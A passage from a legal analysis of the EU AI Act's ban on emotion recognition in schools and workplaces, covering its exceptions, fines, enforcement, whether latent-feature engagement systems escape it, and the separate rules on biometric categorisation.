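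The Act does not say that biometric data must be the only source of an inferred emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that the ban covers only emotions "deriving strictly from biometric data", which a provider might take to mean that adding any other input avoids the ban. That reading would let a company legalise a voice analyser by attaching a transcript to it. The Commission accepts that a system may combine several biometric inputs, such as a face and brain signals, but does not discuss combining them with text.

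A sensible test is whether the voice affects the result. Wen and colleagues compared versions with and without voice embeddings, and an authority could ask a provider to do the same. The comparison is harder with a general multimodal model that receives the sound directly and produces no separate transcript. A tester could have a synthetic voice read the pupil's words in a neutral tone. If the score changes, the model was using more than the words.

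## Whom the ban covers, its exceptions and its penalties

The ban applies in only two settings and has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so a company that loses the argument about emotions and biometric data can still argue about where and why people use its product.

### Education institutions

The Act does not define "education institution", but the European Commission reads the term broadly in paragraph 255 of its Guidelines. It covers public and private institutions at every level, including vocational schools and continuing training, for students of any age, online or in person. National education authorities have normally accredited or approved these institutions, which may award certificates or run courses that people must attend to get one. The Commission also applies the ban to applicants, so a university may not use emotion recognition in its entrance tests.

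Kupiec includes everything from nurseries to lifelong learning programmes, and treats the institution's authority over its learners as decisive. His test and the Commission's description can lead to different results. A website that sells photography courses and gives finishers a certificate has one of the Commission's typical features, but little authority over customers who can stop whenever they like. A nursery awards no certificates but has great authority over the children. Kupiec's test is the better guide in such cases because the ban rests largely on unequal power, and the Commission's wording ("normally", "may") allows this reading.

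The ban can apply to software in a school but not outside one. Suppose a language app listens to learners' voices and offers easier exercises when they sound frustrated. The Commission considers the app outside the ban when someone uses it to learn outside an education institution, but the ban applies if a school requires its students to use it.

Many schools would do something in between. If a teacher only recommends the app, pupils who install it are probably still using it privately under the Commission's wording. Offering bonus marks for using the app comes much closer to requiring it, because pupils who refuse miss out on those marks. If the school also receives reports on how frustrated each pupil sounded, it can hardly claim that the app runs outside the institution, even if every pupil signed up voluntarily.

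### Teachers as workers

The ban also protects teachers, because a school is a workplace. The Commission gives the example of an institution that uses emotion recognition on both teachers and students, which it considers prohibited under both the workplace and education grounds. It reads "workplace" as broadly as "education institution", covering contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The ban would therefore still apply if the webcam system scored how enthusiastic the teacher looks instead of assessing students.

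Teachers may end up with more protection than their students. Article 2(11) of the Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, but it does not mention students. The Commission gives the example of a national law that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

It is less clear whether the ban covers parents. The Commission allows a call centre to detect anger in its customers' voices because the customers do not work there. By the same reasoning, a school office could analyse the voice of a parent who calls for signs of emotion. But the article refers to "a natural person" in the area of education institutions and does not require that person to be a student, so a court could decide otherwise.

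### Selling, putting into service and using

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits three acts, and different people can commit them.

| Act | Meaning | Who can commit it in education |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Supplying a system in the EU for the first time as a commercial activity, even free of charge | A vendor, or a university that sells its own software |
| Putting into service for this specific purpose | Supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or introducing one's own, for its intended purpose | A vendor, or a school that builds its own system |
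| Use | Operating the system at any later time, including misuse | A school, a self-employed teacher, and possibly an employed teacher who acts alone |

The phrase "for this specific purpose" follows only "the putting into service" in the article, so a vendor cannot assume that it also limits placing on the market or use.

The Commission explains that the Act also covers foreign providers if they sell in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. An American company that scores Spanish pupils on servers in Texas is therefore covered. The Act's exclusion for open-source software does not extend to prohibited practices, so open-source systems are also subject to the ban.

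A school remains responsible for a banned use even if the vendor's terms forbid it. In the Commission's example, the ban applies to an employer that uses a system to infer its workers' emotions, even though the provider's contract excludes that use. The ban also covers systems that a school bought years ago. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, leaves older high-risk systems largely exempt from the high-risk duties, but expressly does not extend that exemption to the prohibitions in Article 5.

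According to the Commission, an employed teacher who follows the school's procedures is not a deployer, because the school is the one using the system. The position is less clear if a teacher acts alone, for example by uploading a video of a lesson to a general chatbot and asking which pupils looked bored, although the school forbids this. The Act's exclusion for purely personal use does not apply, because the teacher is working. An authority could treat the teacher as the deployer for acting outside the school's procedures. If the head teacher knew and did nothing, the school would struggle to deny that the use took place under its authority.

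The chatbot's provider may not know that the video comes from a classroom. The Commission accepts that providers of general-purpose systems often cannot tell where people use an emotion recognition function, or whether an exception applies. It suggests that they prohibit such use in their terms and explain the rule in their instructions. It also expects them to act if they learn that a customer is breaking the rule.

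### Medical reasons

The Commission interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the label by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. Any use must be strictly necessary and limited in time, scale and the people it covers. The institution must also check whether something less intrusive would work. Its own "needs" do not count as a reason, and it may not use the data for any other purpose. Kupiec stresses that an institution must prove necessity rather than simply assert it.

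According to the Commission, schools may use emotion recognition to assist students with autism, or to improve accessibility for blind or deaf students. They may not use it to assess students' general wellbeing, or to detect burnout or depression. Support for an autistic student addresses that student's known need, whereas wellbeing monitoring usually covers every student in case one has a problem.

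In its autism example, the Commission notes that emotion recognition systems could help students understand other people's emotions. But if an autistic student wore glasses that report when a classmate seems annoyed, the software would analyse the faces of classmates who have no medical need for it. The Commission does not discuss those classmates' position, or say whether such assistive products need a CE mark as medical devices, as therapeutic products do. A school would face less legal risk if the glasses stored nothing and showed the result only to the student who needs it.

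The Commission does not allow systems that detect depression, even though depression is a medical condition and Kupiec counts prevention and diagnosis as medical purposes. The Commission's example follows a passage on monitoring general wellbeing, which suggests that it was thinking of screening whole groups. Elsewhere it says that the ban does not cover medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination. A psychiatrist who uses a certified device with one patient who happens to be a student would therefore probably be acting lawfully, but a school psychologist who uses the same device on every new pupil probably would not.

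### Safety reasons

Safety means protecting life and health. The Commission excludes protecting property from theft or fraud, and Kupiec adds that an institution's general security interests are not enough. A university therefore cannot justify software that looks for nervous faces in an online exam as a way to prevent cheating.

A vocational school could argue that it needs to measure boredom or stress in students working at a lathe, as with employees who operate dangerous machines. It would still have to explain why a guard that stops the machine when a hand comes too close is not enough. The Commission forbids employers to use such data to assess performance, so the school could not use the measurements to mark students either.

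A system for detecting suicidal students is the hardest case. Its purpose is to save lives, which the safety exception protects, but it would probably have to detect signs of depression, which the Commission says schools may not do. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban might cover suicidal intentions, and the Commission does not say how the safety exception applies to them. Scanning every face in a school all year would almost certainly fail the strict necessity requirement. Short-term monitoring of one student at known risk, on a specialist's written advice, is more likely to meet it, though talking to the student is less intrusive and the specialist may well learn more that way.

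A system that qualifies for either exception is still an emotion recognition system. The Commission classes it as high-risk, and the school must tell people it is in use.

### Role-play and training

The Commission also allows emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, provided that the results cannot affect anyone's evaluation or certification. A drama student may use a system that checks whether their expression looks angry, but the ban applies if the instructor uses the result for the final mark. Similarly, the Commission allows employees to train with such systems, provided that the people responsible for personnel decisions do not see the results.

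The Act itself contains no exception for role-play. To explain the Commission's position, Kupiec reads the ban as covering only outputs that can affect a learner's legal or factual situation. He warns that it becomes less clear whether the ban applies when an institution is likely to reuse practice results for other purposes. A drama school could reduce the risk of reuse by keeping the results on the student's own device.

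The maker of the webcam system probably could not use this argument by promising that engagement scores will never influence marks. The Commission prohibits inferring students' interest and attention whether or not this affects their marks, and allows it only for role-play. Kupiec's principle is broader but does not help much either, because a teacher who sees a score of 20 beside a pupil's name may call on that pupil, move them to another seat or phone their parents. Each of these changes the pupil's factual situation.

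### Research and where the exemption ends

Two provisions exempt research from the whole Act. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their outputs, if they were built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not real-world testing, which means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

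The first exemption depends on what the system was made for as well as on the purpose of the study. Under Recital 25, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, an AI system that researchers use but that was not made solely for research stays subject to the Act. Education researchers who build their own emotion classifier for a classroom study can therefore claim the exemption. If they buy a commercial emotion reader for the same study, they probably cannot. A system that researchers build around a general encoder such as CLIP falls between these cases, because the researchers developed the complete system for their study but OpenAI did not make CLIP solely for that purpose.

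Companies have less freedom than scientists to experiment in classrooms. The Act has special rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions with participants' informed consent. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended these rules to more products, but they still apply "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5". A company therefore cannot test a banned system in a real class, even as a pilot. The pilot would be illegal even if every parent consented, because the ban has no exception for consent.

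The limits are easiest to see in a project that grows. A university team develops software that estimates students' interest from webcam video:

1. The team trains the software on volunteers in a laboratory. This is research before any market or service, so the Act does not apply.
2. It runs the software in live lectures for a term. Only the researchers see the scores, which they use for a scientific article. Article 2(6) should still apply, because the system has no other purpose. If the team is also preparing a product for sale, the purpose is no longer solely scientific, and Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real lectures.
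3. It begins to send the scores to lecturers so that they can improve their teaching. The outputs now serve teaching as well as science, and the exemption probably ends here.
4. The university offers the software to all departments as a campus service. It has put its own system into service and is both provider and deployer. The ban applies.
5. A spin-off company sells the software to other universities. The company places it on the market, and its customers use it.

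The third step would be less clear if the lecturers received the scores as part of an experiment, for instance one in which only half of them see the scores. The purpose might still be entirely scientific, but the students of those lecturers would be in much the same position as if the university had bought the system. The Act has no rule for this case. An authority would presumably look at whether the experiment had a research question, a fixed end and ethical approval, or was really an ordinary service labelled as an experiment. The Commission says that research must follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law even when the Act does not apply.

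### Fines

Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest fines, which can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A technology group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million.

The maximum fine for small and medium-sized enterprises is the lower of the two amounts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million can therefore be fined at most €280,000. The July amendment created a similar rule for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown this category, but only for lesser infringements. A company with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum of €3.5 million if it still counts as medium-sized, but €35 million if it is a small mid-cap.

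Each member state decides whether and to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. A state school might therefore face no fine for a practice that would get a private school heavily fined. National penalties may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

The Commission concludes from the size of the fines that the scope of the prohibitions "should be interpreted narrowly". This is hard to reconcile with its broad readings of "emotions", "workplace" and "education institutions". A company facing a fine could cite that conclusion to challenge much of the rest of the Guidelines.

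### Authorities and the enforcement record

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. When a case affects several countries, the authority must inform the Commission and the other countries' authorities, and the Commission can ultimately decide whether the system is a prohibited practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the ban within the EU's own institutions.

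Since the July amendment, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or corporate group. National authorities still supervise schools that use these systems. If a teacher asks such a chatbot to find the bored pupils, the AI Office would deal with the chatbot's maker and a national authority would deal with the school. The national authority can ask the AI Office to examine the maker, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

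Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledge delays. Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) notes in *AI systems prohibited under the AI Act* that people have also been able to take legal action over prohibited systems since 2 February 2025, for example if a system harmed someone.

A limited search of web pages and news reports in December 2026 found no investigation, complaint or ruling under Article 5(1)(f). Complaints often stay confidential, so the search may have missed some. The closest precedent that the Future of Privacy Forum discusses is still the Budapest Bank decision of 2022, which was based on data protection law.

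## The argument that systems without emotion labels escape the ban

With no ruling under Article 5(1)(f) to go by, the webcam company's defence is only as good as its reasoning. Set out in full, it has three premises:

1. The ban covers only systems that infer emotions.
2. A system infers an emotion only if it outputs emotion labels or learned from them.
3. A latent-feature system does neither.

If all three premises are true, the ban does not cover latent-feature systems. Apart from the dispute about intentions, premise 1 restates the article, so the argument depends on the other two.

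### Who makes the argument

A limited search in December 2026 found no paper, vendor or lawyer stating the whole argument. The version above is reconstructed from the wording of the Act.

The text closest to making this argument is *Emotion AI and AI Act Compliance*, an article by the founder of MorphCast, which sells facial emotion recognition software. The founder had Google's Gemini chatbot assess several uses of the software against the draft Act of January 2024. In one, a teacher on a video call sees scores for each student's engagement and attention. The assessment rates this use as low-risk, but it doesn't claim that the absence of emotion labels exempts the system from the ban. It warns that the scores "can indirectly imply emotional states" and that the use might conflict with the Act.

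Other companies interpret the rules differently. iMotions accepts that its facial expression analysis and voice analysis are emotion recognition systems. BLUESKEYE AI says the ban covers "felt emotion recognition" and classifies its own "apparent emotion recognition" as high-risk. That distinction would help a vendor in a school no more than it helps Retorio. Wen and colleagues place most of their emotion forecasting outside the Act's rules because it uses only text, not because it lacks labels. In the trade press, UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, which addresses employers, describes "facial expression engagement analytics" on video calls as a banned feature, although the name doesn't mention an emotion.

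### Why labels might matter

The company's best argument rests on the wording of the Act. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, and the ban concerns AI systems "to infer emotions". By contrast, the Act's ban on manipulative AI covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour. The legislature could have worded the ban on inferring emotions in the same way, but did not. The European Commission also counts the ban on inferring emotions among the prohibitions "linked to a very specific purpose of the system". The company can therefore argue that its system exists to predict engagement, and that any emotional information in the embeddings is a by-product.

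According to the law firm Freshfields, a system's intended purpose also determines whether it is high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

The company can also argue that, with fines this large, it should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. The Commission itself says that the prohibitions need to be read narrowly because of the size of the fines. The company can check the labels in its training data before it sells anything. It has to run tests to learn what several hundred unlabelled numbers represent, and those tests may be inconclusive. This is a fair point about legal certainty, but the company chose the encoder and is better placed than anyone else to test it.

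The company could also point to paragraph 270 of the Guidelines, where the Commission allows some incidental inference. Its examples include care robots, monitors that analyse the voices of emergency callers, and systems that look for aggressive behaviour at football stadiums. A stadium system will sometimes analyse security guards at work, but the Commission places it outside the ban because its "primary objective" is not to assess employees' emotions. Whoever runs it must still take precautions against screening employees and ensure that they suffer no disadvantage.

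The webcam company might say by analogy that its primary objective is to measure engagement, but the analogy is poor. The stadium system analyses guards only because they stand in front of the crowd, whereas the webcam system was built to analyse pupils, and their teacher acts on the scores. Paragraph 270 excuses a system that picks up people it was not meant to analyse. It does not address a system that infers something it should not about the people it was built to analyse.

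The Future of Privacy Forum's doubt about secondary functions also covers meeting transcription software that can detect how speakers feel. If the Commission's view of eye tracking in exams is a guide, a school that bought such software would have to keep the emotion function switched off. A latent-feature system has no separate emotion function to disable. Any inference it makes about emotions is an intermediate step in computing the score, and nobody sees it separately.

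### Why labels are not necessary

Premise 2 is false if a system can infer emotions without naming any. MorphCast's software for psychologists reports valence and arousal, roughly how pleasant a feeling is and how agitated the person is. High arousal with negative valence may mean anger or fear. A developer could train a model only on these two numbers and display nothing else, so no named emotion would appear at any stage. The system would still infer emotions. The Commission lists "emotional arousal" among the things that exam software may not detect.

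Premise 2 would still be false if the company counted any rating of a feeling as a label, because a model can learn about emotions without such ratings. The Commission's explanation of inferring includes machine learning and does not require labelled data. A footnote adds that inferred data often come from a search for correlations and patterns. The results with probes show that general encoders learn to distinguish many expressions in this way. This does not prove that the webcam system infers emotions, because its prediction head may ignore what the encoder has learned.

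In the Guidelines, the Commission also rejects two ways of circumventing the Act's bans. It says that a provider cannot avoid the ban on emotion recognition by calling an emotion an attitude. It also says that collecting facial images of one group after another is still prohibited as untargeted scraping where the result is "functionally the same" as scraping everything at once.

Applied to emotions, this reasoning is a problem for the two companies whose formulas always agree on a pupil's engagement score. One company's product first infers boredom and confusion from the pupil's face, and it hardly matters that the teacher never sees those results. If that product is illegal, it is difficult to explain why the competitor's should be legal when nobody could tell them apart in use. However, real products rarely have an equivalent that calculates emotions explicitly. Without one, an authority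 would have to show by other means that an engagement score functions as an emotion score.

The Commission goes furthest in footnote 152 of the Guidelines, where it suggests that, when a company places a system on the market, it may be enough that the technology is "capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, this would defeat the webcam company's defence, since anyone with labelled faces could train a small emotion classifier on the system's embeddings.

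The Commission can hardly mean it literally, because paragraph 41 of the same document lets companies sell general-purpose systems that can recognise emotions if they take some precautions. Under the more workable idea in paragraph 40, providers should not sell systems "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. A system's ability to recognise emotions would then count when a school is likely to use it. The ban would cover an emotion reader sold to schools with its emotion display hidden behind a settings menu. It would probably not cover the webcam system, which has no hidden display, because few teachers will train their own classifier.

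### Horiuchi's proposal

Horiuchi proposes a rule for future regulation under which the missing label would make no difference. It would apply when technology produces a representation of an identifiable person, and somebody presents or treats it as evidence of how that person thinks, feels or attends, among other things. The representation can be a score, a ranking or a vector (a list of numbers, such as an embedding). Calling it "engagement" or "an embedding" would not avoid the rule if its documented or actual function gave it such a meaning. Horiuchi does not offer the rule as an interpretation of the AI Act.

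The proposed rule would cover more than the ban does, but in most cases it would impose duties rather than a prohibition. It would cover the webcam system's score even if attention is not an emotion, because the teacher treats the score as evidence of how a pupil attends. If attention monitoring affected discipline or access to education, Horiuchi would require safeguards such as independent review and a way to contest the result. Stricter existing laws, such as the ban, would still apply.

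Horiuchi's proposed rule would cover a number because of the meaning people give it. In one respect, the rule is narrower than a literal reading of footnote 152, because it would not cover a system merely for what it could do: "General technical capability is insufficient." Nor would it cover a variable merely because it correlates with a mental state. This matters for embeddings, in which a researcher who looks hard enough can find a correlation with almost anything.

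### Whether latent-feature systems really avoid labels

Premise 3 is false for a product built like the system of Sümer and colleagues, whose encoder was trained on emotion labels before a prediction head was trained to predict engagement. The ban concerns AI systems, and the head is only the last part of one. The premise looks true by definition because a latent-feature system outputs no emotion labels and its head is trained on none.

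The company could reply that only the head's training matters. If that were right, any developer could escape the ban by training a system in two stages or buying the emotion-trained part from someone else. The reasons for the ban do not support this distinction, because pupils would face the same camera and the same scores.

Counting all of an encoder's training data creates the opposite problem. Some of CLIP's training captions must have mentioned feelings, and general multimodal models have learned from a vast amount of text about them. If every such mention counts as an emotion label, premise 3 is false even for a CLIP-based system that only counts raised hands. The premise still holds for a system built on HuBERT, which learned from sound alone.

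Training history is therefore a poor legal boundary, but it is still useful evidence. People adapt an encoder to emotional faces so that it preserves the differences between expressions. A developer who then chooses this encoder for a classroom product, when general ones are freely available, will struggle to argue that those differences were irrelevant.

### Four possible tests

If labels do not decide whether a system infers emotions, an authority needs some other test.

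One way to apply the ban is to look only at the output and check whether the system reports an emotion. This test takes little effort and is predictable, and both sides can check the result by using the product for an hour. But it rewards companies for renaming what they measure, and a company that calculates boredom but displays only engagement would pass.

Intended purpose is the test with the strongest support in the text of the Act. A provider that advertises a way to "spot bored pupils early" is selling a boredom detector, even if the product never displays an emotion label. The weakness of this test is that the provider writes the documents that show the purpose, and a careful provider will leave out the word "bored". It cannot remove every sign of the purpose, though, because it has to give schools a reason to buy the product.

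Purpose is also harder to establish when emotion is only a means to an end. A company that wants to predict engagement may build a boredom detector as a step towards it. It makes sense to count detecting boredom as one of the system's purposes, because the engineers intended it. But a prediction head may learn to use signs of boredom without anyone intending it to. Under a test based on purpose, that system escapes the ban, even when its scores depend on boredom just as much.

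A capability test would cover such a system, but it would also cover many others. Two small multimodal models could already classify some students' expressions with only a written instruction to guide them, so schools would have to give up most AI tutors that accept images. Even software that takes attendance by recognising faces might be illegal, because Rubab and colleagues could search face recognition embeddings for people who were smiling. These restrictions would be far out of proportion to the benefit, since most of these products will never give a school any information about a pupil's feelings.

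The last possibility is to look at actual use. The Commission says the ban on use includes misuse, even misuse nobody could have foreseen. Kupiec argues for a functional reading that takes into account how an institution relies on the system in its routines. This would catch a school that treats a neutral score as a measure of boredom. But a provider cannot know at the time of sale what every school will do, and the same software could be legal in one classroom and illegal in the next. The problem of the smile counter, where the software reports an expression and the teacher infers the emotion, also remains unresolved.

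The best solution is probably to apply an intended-purpose test to companies that sell a system and an actual-use test to schools. Intended purpose suits sellers because, at the time of sale, the system has documents but has not yet been used in a classroom. The system's outputs and capabilities would then be evidence of its intended purpose or its actual use. The Act does not set out this division, but the division fits the three acts that Article 5(1)(f) prohibits, and it explains why paragraph 41 requires so little of companies that sell general-purpose systems. Providers should also consult the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on transparency duties, dated 20 July 2026, which include a section on the notion of an emotion recognition system.

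### The tests applied to four systems

The table shows that whether a system is covered depends heavily on the choice of test. "Covered" means that the system would count as inferring emotions. For the ban to apply, its other conditions would still have to be met.

| System | Output | Intended purpose | Capability | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-trained encoder predicting engagement | Not covered, unless engagement itself is an emotion | Depends on what the provider says the score means | Covered | Covered if staff treat low scores as boredom |
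| General encoder predicting exam results from faces | Not covered | Not covered if it only forecasts results | Probably covered | Not covered, unless staff read the forecast as a sign of feelings |
| Gaze embedding for exam monitoring | Not covered | Not covered if it only looks for forbidden material | Depends on what the embedding contains | Covered if staff use it to find nervous students |
| Voice tutor that softens when a student sounds upset | Not covered, unless its replies mention the feeling | Covered if the provider designed it to do this | Covered | Covered |

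A company's case is weakest if its system uses an emotion-trained encoder. The system's engagement score might still depend mostly on head direction, which predicted engagement at least as well as expression did in the German classrooms. The company would need evidence that the score does, and its choice of encoder would count against it.

The argument is strongest for systems that predict exam results. An exam result is not a feeling, and a developer can train the prediction head on past marks without anybody judging a pupil's mood. The system might rely on tiredness, glasses or the room behind the pupil. If tests showed that it mainly picked out anxious faces, a court that looked only at its purpose would still leave it outside the ban, but one that considered how it works might not. Either way, the system could break other rules, including those on discrimination.

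The Commission allows eye tracking in exams, but an embedding of the eyes may contain more than gaze direction. Bird & Bird mention devices that measure pupil dilation to infer attraction, and the same images could show fear. A provider can reduce the risk by converting each embedding into a point on the screen and discarding the rest. Kupiec is stricter about how the result is worded, and considers an output such as "likely intent to glance off-screen" to be covered because it attributes an intention to the student.

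### Tutors built on general-purpose models

The voice tutor changes only its replies. It may never display a score, and no teacher needs to see one. Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) have already built similar tutors that respond to facial expressions, described in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*. They tested tutors based on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 960 simulated conversations. A language model played each student and chose the student's reactions from videos of real people imitating facial expressions.

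One version of the tutor received a written description of the student's face. Software measured the strength of individual facial movements, such as a lowered eyebrow, and fixed rules turned the measurements into phrases like "moderately smiles". Another version received the video frame with the strongest expression. There were also two comparison versions: one received only the text of the conversation, and the other received the text and a random frame from the video.

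Five people compared the replies in a sample of 300 conversations. For all three models, they found that the tutor with written descriptions responded more to the student's face than the text-only tutor did. On a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, the average preference for the tutor with descriptions was 0.17 with Gemini, 0.35 with GPT and 0.51 with Claude. Using the image with the strongest expression also led to more responsive replies than using a random image.

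The face-reading software passed no emotion labels to the tutor, but the tutor's standing instructions were to consider what the student's expression "implies about their current emotional and cognitive state". These instructions may also explain part of the result. Feng and colleagues gave them to both versions designed to respond to faces but to none of the comparison versions, including the one with a random image. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from better information about the face and how much from the instruction to pay attention to it.

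For a European school, that sentence would matter more than the missing labels. It states what the developer wanted the system to do, and the model can follow it only by inferring something about the student's emotions. If a school required pupils to use such a tutor, the case would closely resemble the language app that responds to frustrated voices. The ban can apply even if the system never reports the emotion to anyone. Horiuchi's proposal would explicitly cover even a momentary representation that guides an immediate reaction.

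A voice tutor without such an instruction is a harder case. A model trained on many human conversations may become gentler with an unhappy speaker even though nobody asked it to. Its provider could argue that it only responds to a raised or whispering voice, which Recital 18 allows. That is plausible if the tutor lowers its own voice when a student whispers, but much less so if a student says "I got four" in a shaky voice and the tutor replies, "Don't worry, lots of people find this hard." An inspector could play the same words in a calm voice and compare the replies. If the provider knows that its tutor offers comfort only when the voice is shaky and keeps selling it to schools, it can no longer claim that it did not intend this.

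### A paper that claims alignment with the Act

Suen, Hung and Tseng (2026), in *Dual-Model Prediction of Affective Engagement and Vocal Attractiveness from Speaker Expressiveness*, present a system that predicts how engaging learners will find a recorded lecture, using only data from the lecturer. They collected 10,360 video segments from Taiwan's three largest online course platforms. The software measures the lecturer's facial movements, gaze and voice, and turns the words into an embedding. They trained it on ratings from 1 to 5 that learners gave after watching. Because its predictions need no data from viewers, the researchers describe the system as aligned with the AI Act and cite Article 5.

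This argument is probably correct for the learners. Under Article 3(39), an emotion recognition system infers people's emotions from "their biometric data", but this system uses the lecturer's face and voice to predict the audience's engagement. It also predicts an average rating rather than any particular learner's engagement.

The claim overlooks the lecturer, who is at work. If a European university used the system on its staff, the question would be whether it infers the lecturers' own emotions. A provider could argue that it does not, because the system names no emotion and learned only from other people's ratings. The provider could add that the system measures how expressive a lecturer appears, which may have little to do with how the lecturer feels. But Suen and colleagues call their approach "Emotion AI" and describe what it analyses as "affective expressions". A company that repeated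 these words in its brochure would give the authority evidence of the system's purpose. Leaving out viewers' data is good for their privacy, but it does not settle whether Article 5(1)(f) prohibits using the system on staff.

The reported accuracy also calls for caution. The system explained 85 per cent of the variation in average engagement ratings for lecturers it had not encountered in training. Yet the researchers' measure of agreement between learners (0.612) implies that only about 61 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between segments, and that the rest comes from chance differences between raters, which no model should be able to predict. Either one of the figures is wrong, or information about the test segments reached the model during training.

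### What would count as evidence

An authority examining the webcam system would begin with the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, which define its intended purpose. The definition of that term, which the Commission quotes in full, includes sales "statements", so a salesperson's promise to a head teacher could matter as much as the manual. If a product uses a general-purpose model, the authority should also examine its standing instructions.

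The authority should also ask for the training history of the whole system. "We use CLIP" is an incomplete answer, because someone may have adapted CLIP to emotional faces, as Zhao and colleagues did. The file should show which data the encoder was trained on, who adapted it afterwards, and what the company told the people who rated engagement.

Probes reveal only what an embedding contains, and therefore what a system could use. To find out what the score depends on, a tester could prepare pairs of images of the same pupil with the same posture and gaze, smiling in one and scowling in the other. If the scores hardly differ across many pairs, the company has good evidence that expressions do not affect them. If scowls consistently lower the score, expressions do affect it, but the authority still has to connect them to a feeling, because a scowl is a visible expression and the pupil may just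 be thinking hard.

The interface often connects the score to an emotion. A small sad face beside a low score is an emotion label even without words. Advice such as "Try something more exciting" implies that the low score means boredom. Showing only a number, with a note that it reflects posture and gaze, would help the company's case if the tests showed this to be true.

The school has its own records, such as policies, teachers' comments and letters home. Suppose a teacher writes to parents that their son was bored in mathematics, citing his score of 30 as evidence. The school would then find it very hard to argue that it used the system only to measure behaviour, however carefully the company worded the manual.

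## Biometric categorisation and the high-risk rules for education

A latent-feature system that infers no emotions can still sort pupils by their faces or voices, and the AI Act has separate rules for that. Article 5(1)(g) bans software that uses biometric data to infer race, religion and a few other traits. Several other uses in schools are legal but high-risk.

### What counts as biometric categorisation

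Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as an AI system for "assigning natural persons to specific categories on the basis of their biometric data". Software that estimates from a pupil's face whether the pupil is under 13 fits this definition, but software that recognises a pupil's face and marks her present does not, because it identifies her instead of placing her in a category. According to the European Commission, sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, is not biometric categorisation either.

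The definition excludes a system that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Commission's example is a filter on an online marketplace that categorises shoppers' facial features so they can preview a product on themselves. A filter that fits a cartoon hat to a pupil's head during a video lesson would probably be excluded too. A tool that sorts pupils by engagement would not be excluded, because the lesson works without it.

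The definition does not mention sensitive traits, so it covers a lot of harmless software and some that few people would think of as categorisation. An engagement system that uses face embeddings to label each pupil "low", "medium" or "high" seems to meet it, since those are three specific categories. A score of 65 out of 100 is harder to call a category, although a school can easily divide the scale at 40 and 70 itself. The main consequence of meeting the definition alone is that the school must tell people about the system, because the ban and the high-risk rules apply only to categorisation by certain traits.

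### The ban on inferring race, religion and other traits

The European Commission divides Article 5(1)(g) into five conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. Its aim is to work out a person's race, politics, union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

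The list of traits is closed, so a court cannot add to it as it could add boredom to the emotions in Recital 18. In other respects, this ban is wider than the ban on inferring emotions. It applies in shops and police stations as well as schools and has no exception for medical or safety reasons.

Age, gender and health are not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), or "the draft high-risk guidelines", also exclude age and gender from the high-risk category for biometric categorisation, but they include health, genetic data and ethnic origin.

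| What the school's software does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Infers applicants' race from their recorded voices | Banned |
| Guesses pupils' religion from their faces to plan canteen meals | Banned |
| Detects headscarves on camera | Outside the ban, because it sorts by clothing |
| Estimates age from faces to keep young children out of an app | Outside the ban and not high-risk on this ground |
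| Looks for signs of illness in the way pupils walk | Allowed but high-risk |
| Labels a set of training images by skin colour to test for bias | Outside the ban |

The canteen system is illegal even though the school means well, because the ban does not require harm. Showing that nobody can read religion from a face would not help the company either. The Commission's examples are systems that "claim" to deduce race from a voice or religion from a face or tattoo, which suggests that the intended inference matters more than its accuracy. The headscarf detector reveals religion far more reliably than the canteen system, but this ban does not cover it. Data protection and discrimination law still apply.

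The ban does not cover the training images because Article 5(1)(g) exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission explains that developers may need such labels to check that their data represent all groups equally. The maker of the webcam system could therefore label its test videos by skin colour to find out whether the system's scores are less accurate for some pupils. The exemption would not let the maker infer the race of pupils in a live lesson.

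Language software can come close to the high-risk category. A pronunciation tutor might detect from a student's accent that their first language is Turkish and choose exercises accordingly. First language is not on the list, and the tutor uses it only to teach. If the software reported "Turkish background" to the school, it would be much closer to inferring ethnic origin, and so to being high-risk.

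### Unlabelled groups

It is less obvious whether software categorises people if it sorts them into groups that nobody has named. Suppose a company clusters the face embeddings of thousands of pupils and gets four groups. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding has only two numbers, and the groups have these centres:

- Group 1: (0.2, 0.1)
- Group 2: (0.8, 0.2)
- Group 3: (0.3, 0.9)
- Group 4: (0.9, 0.8)

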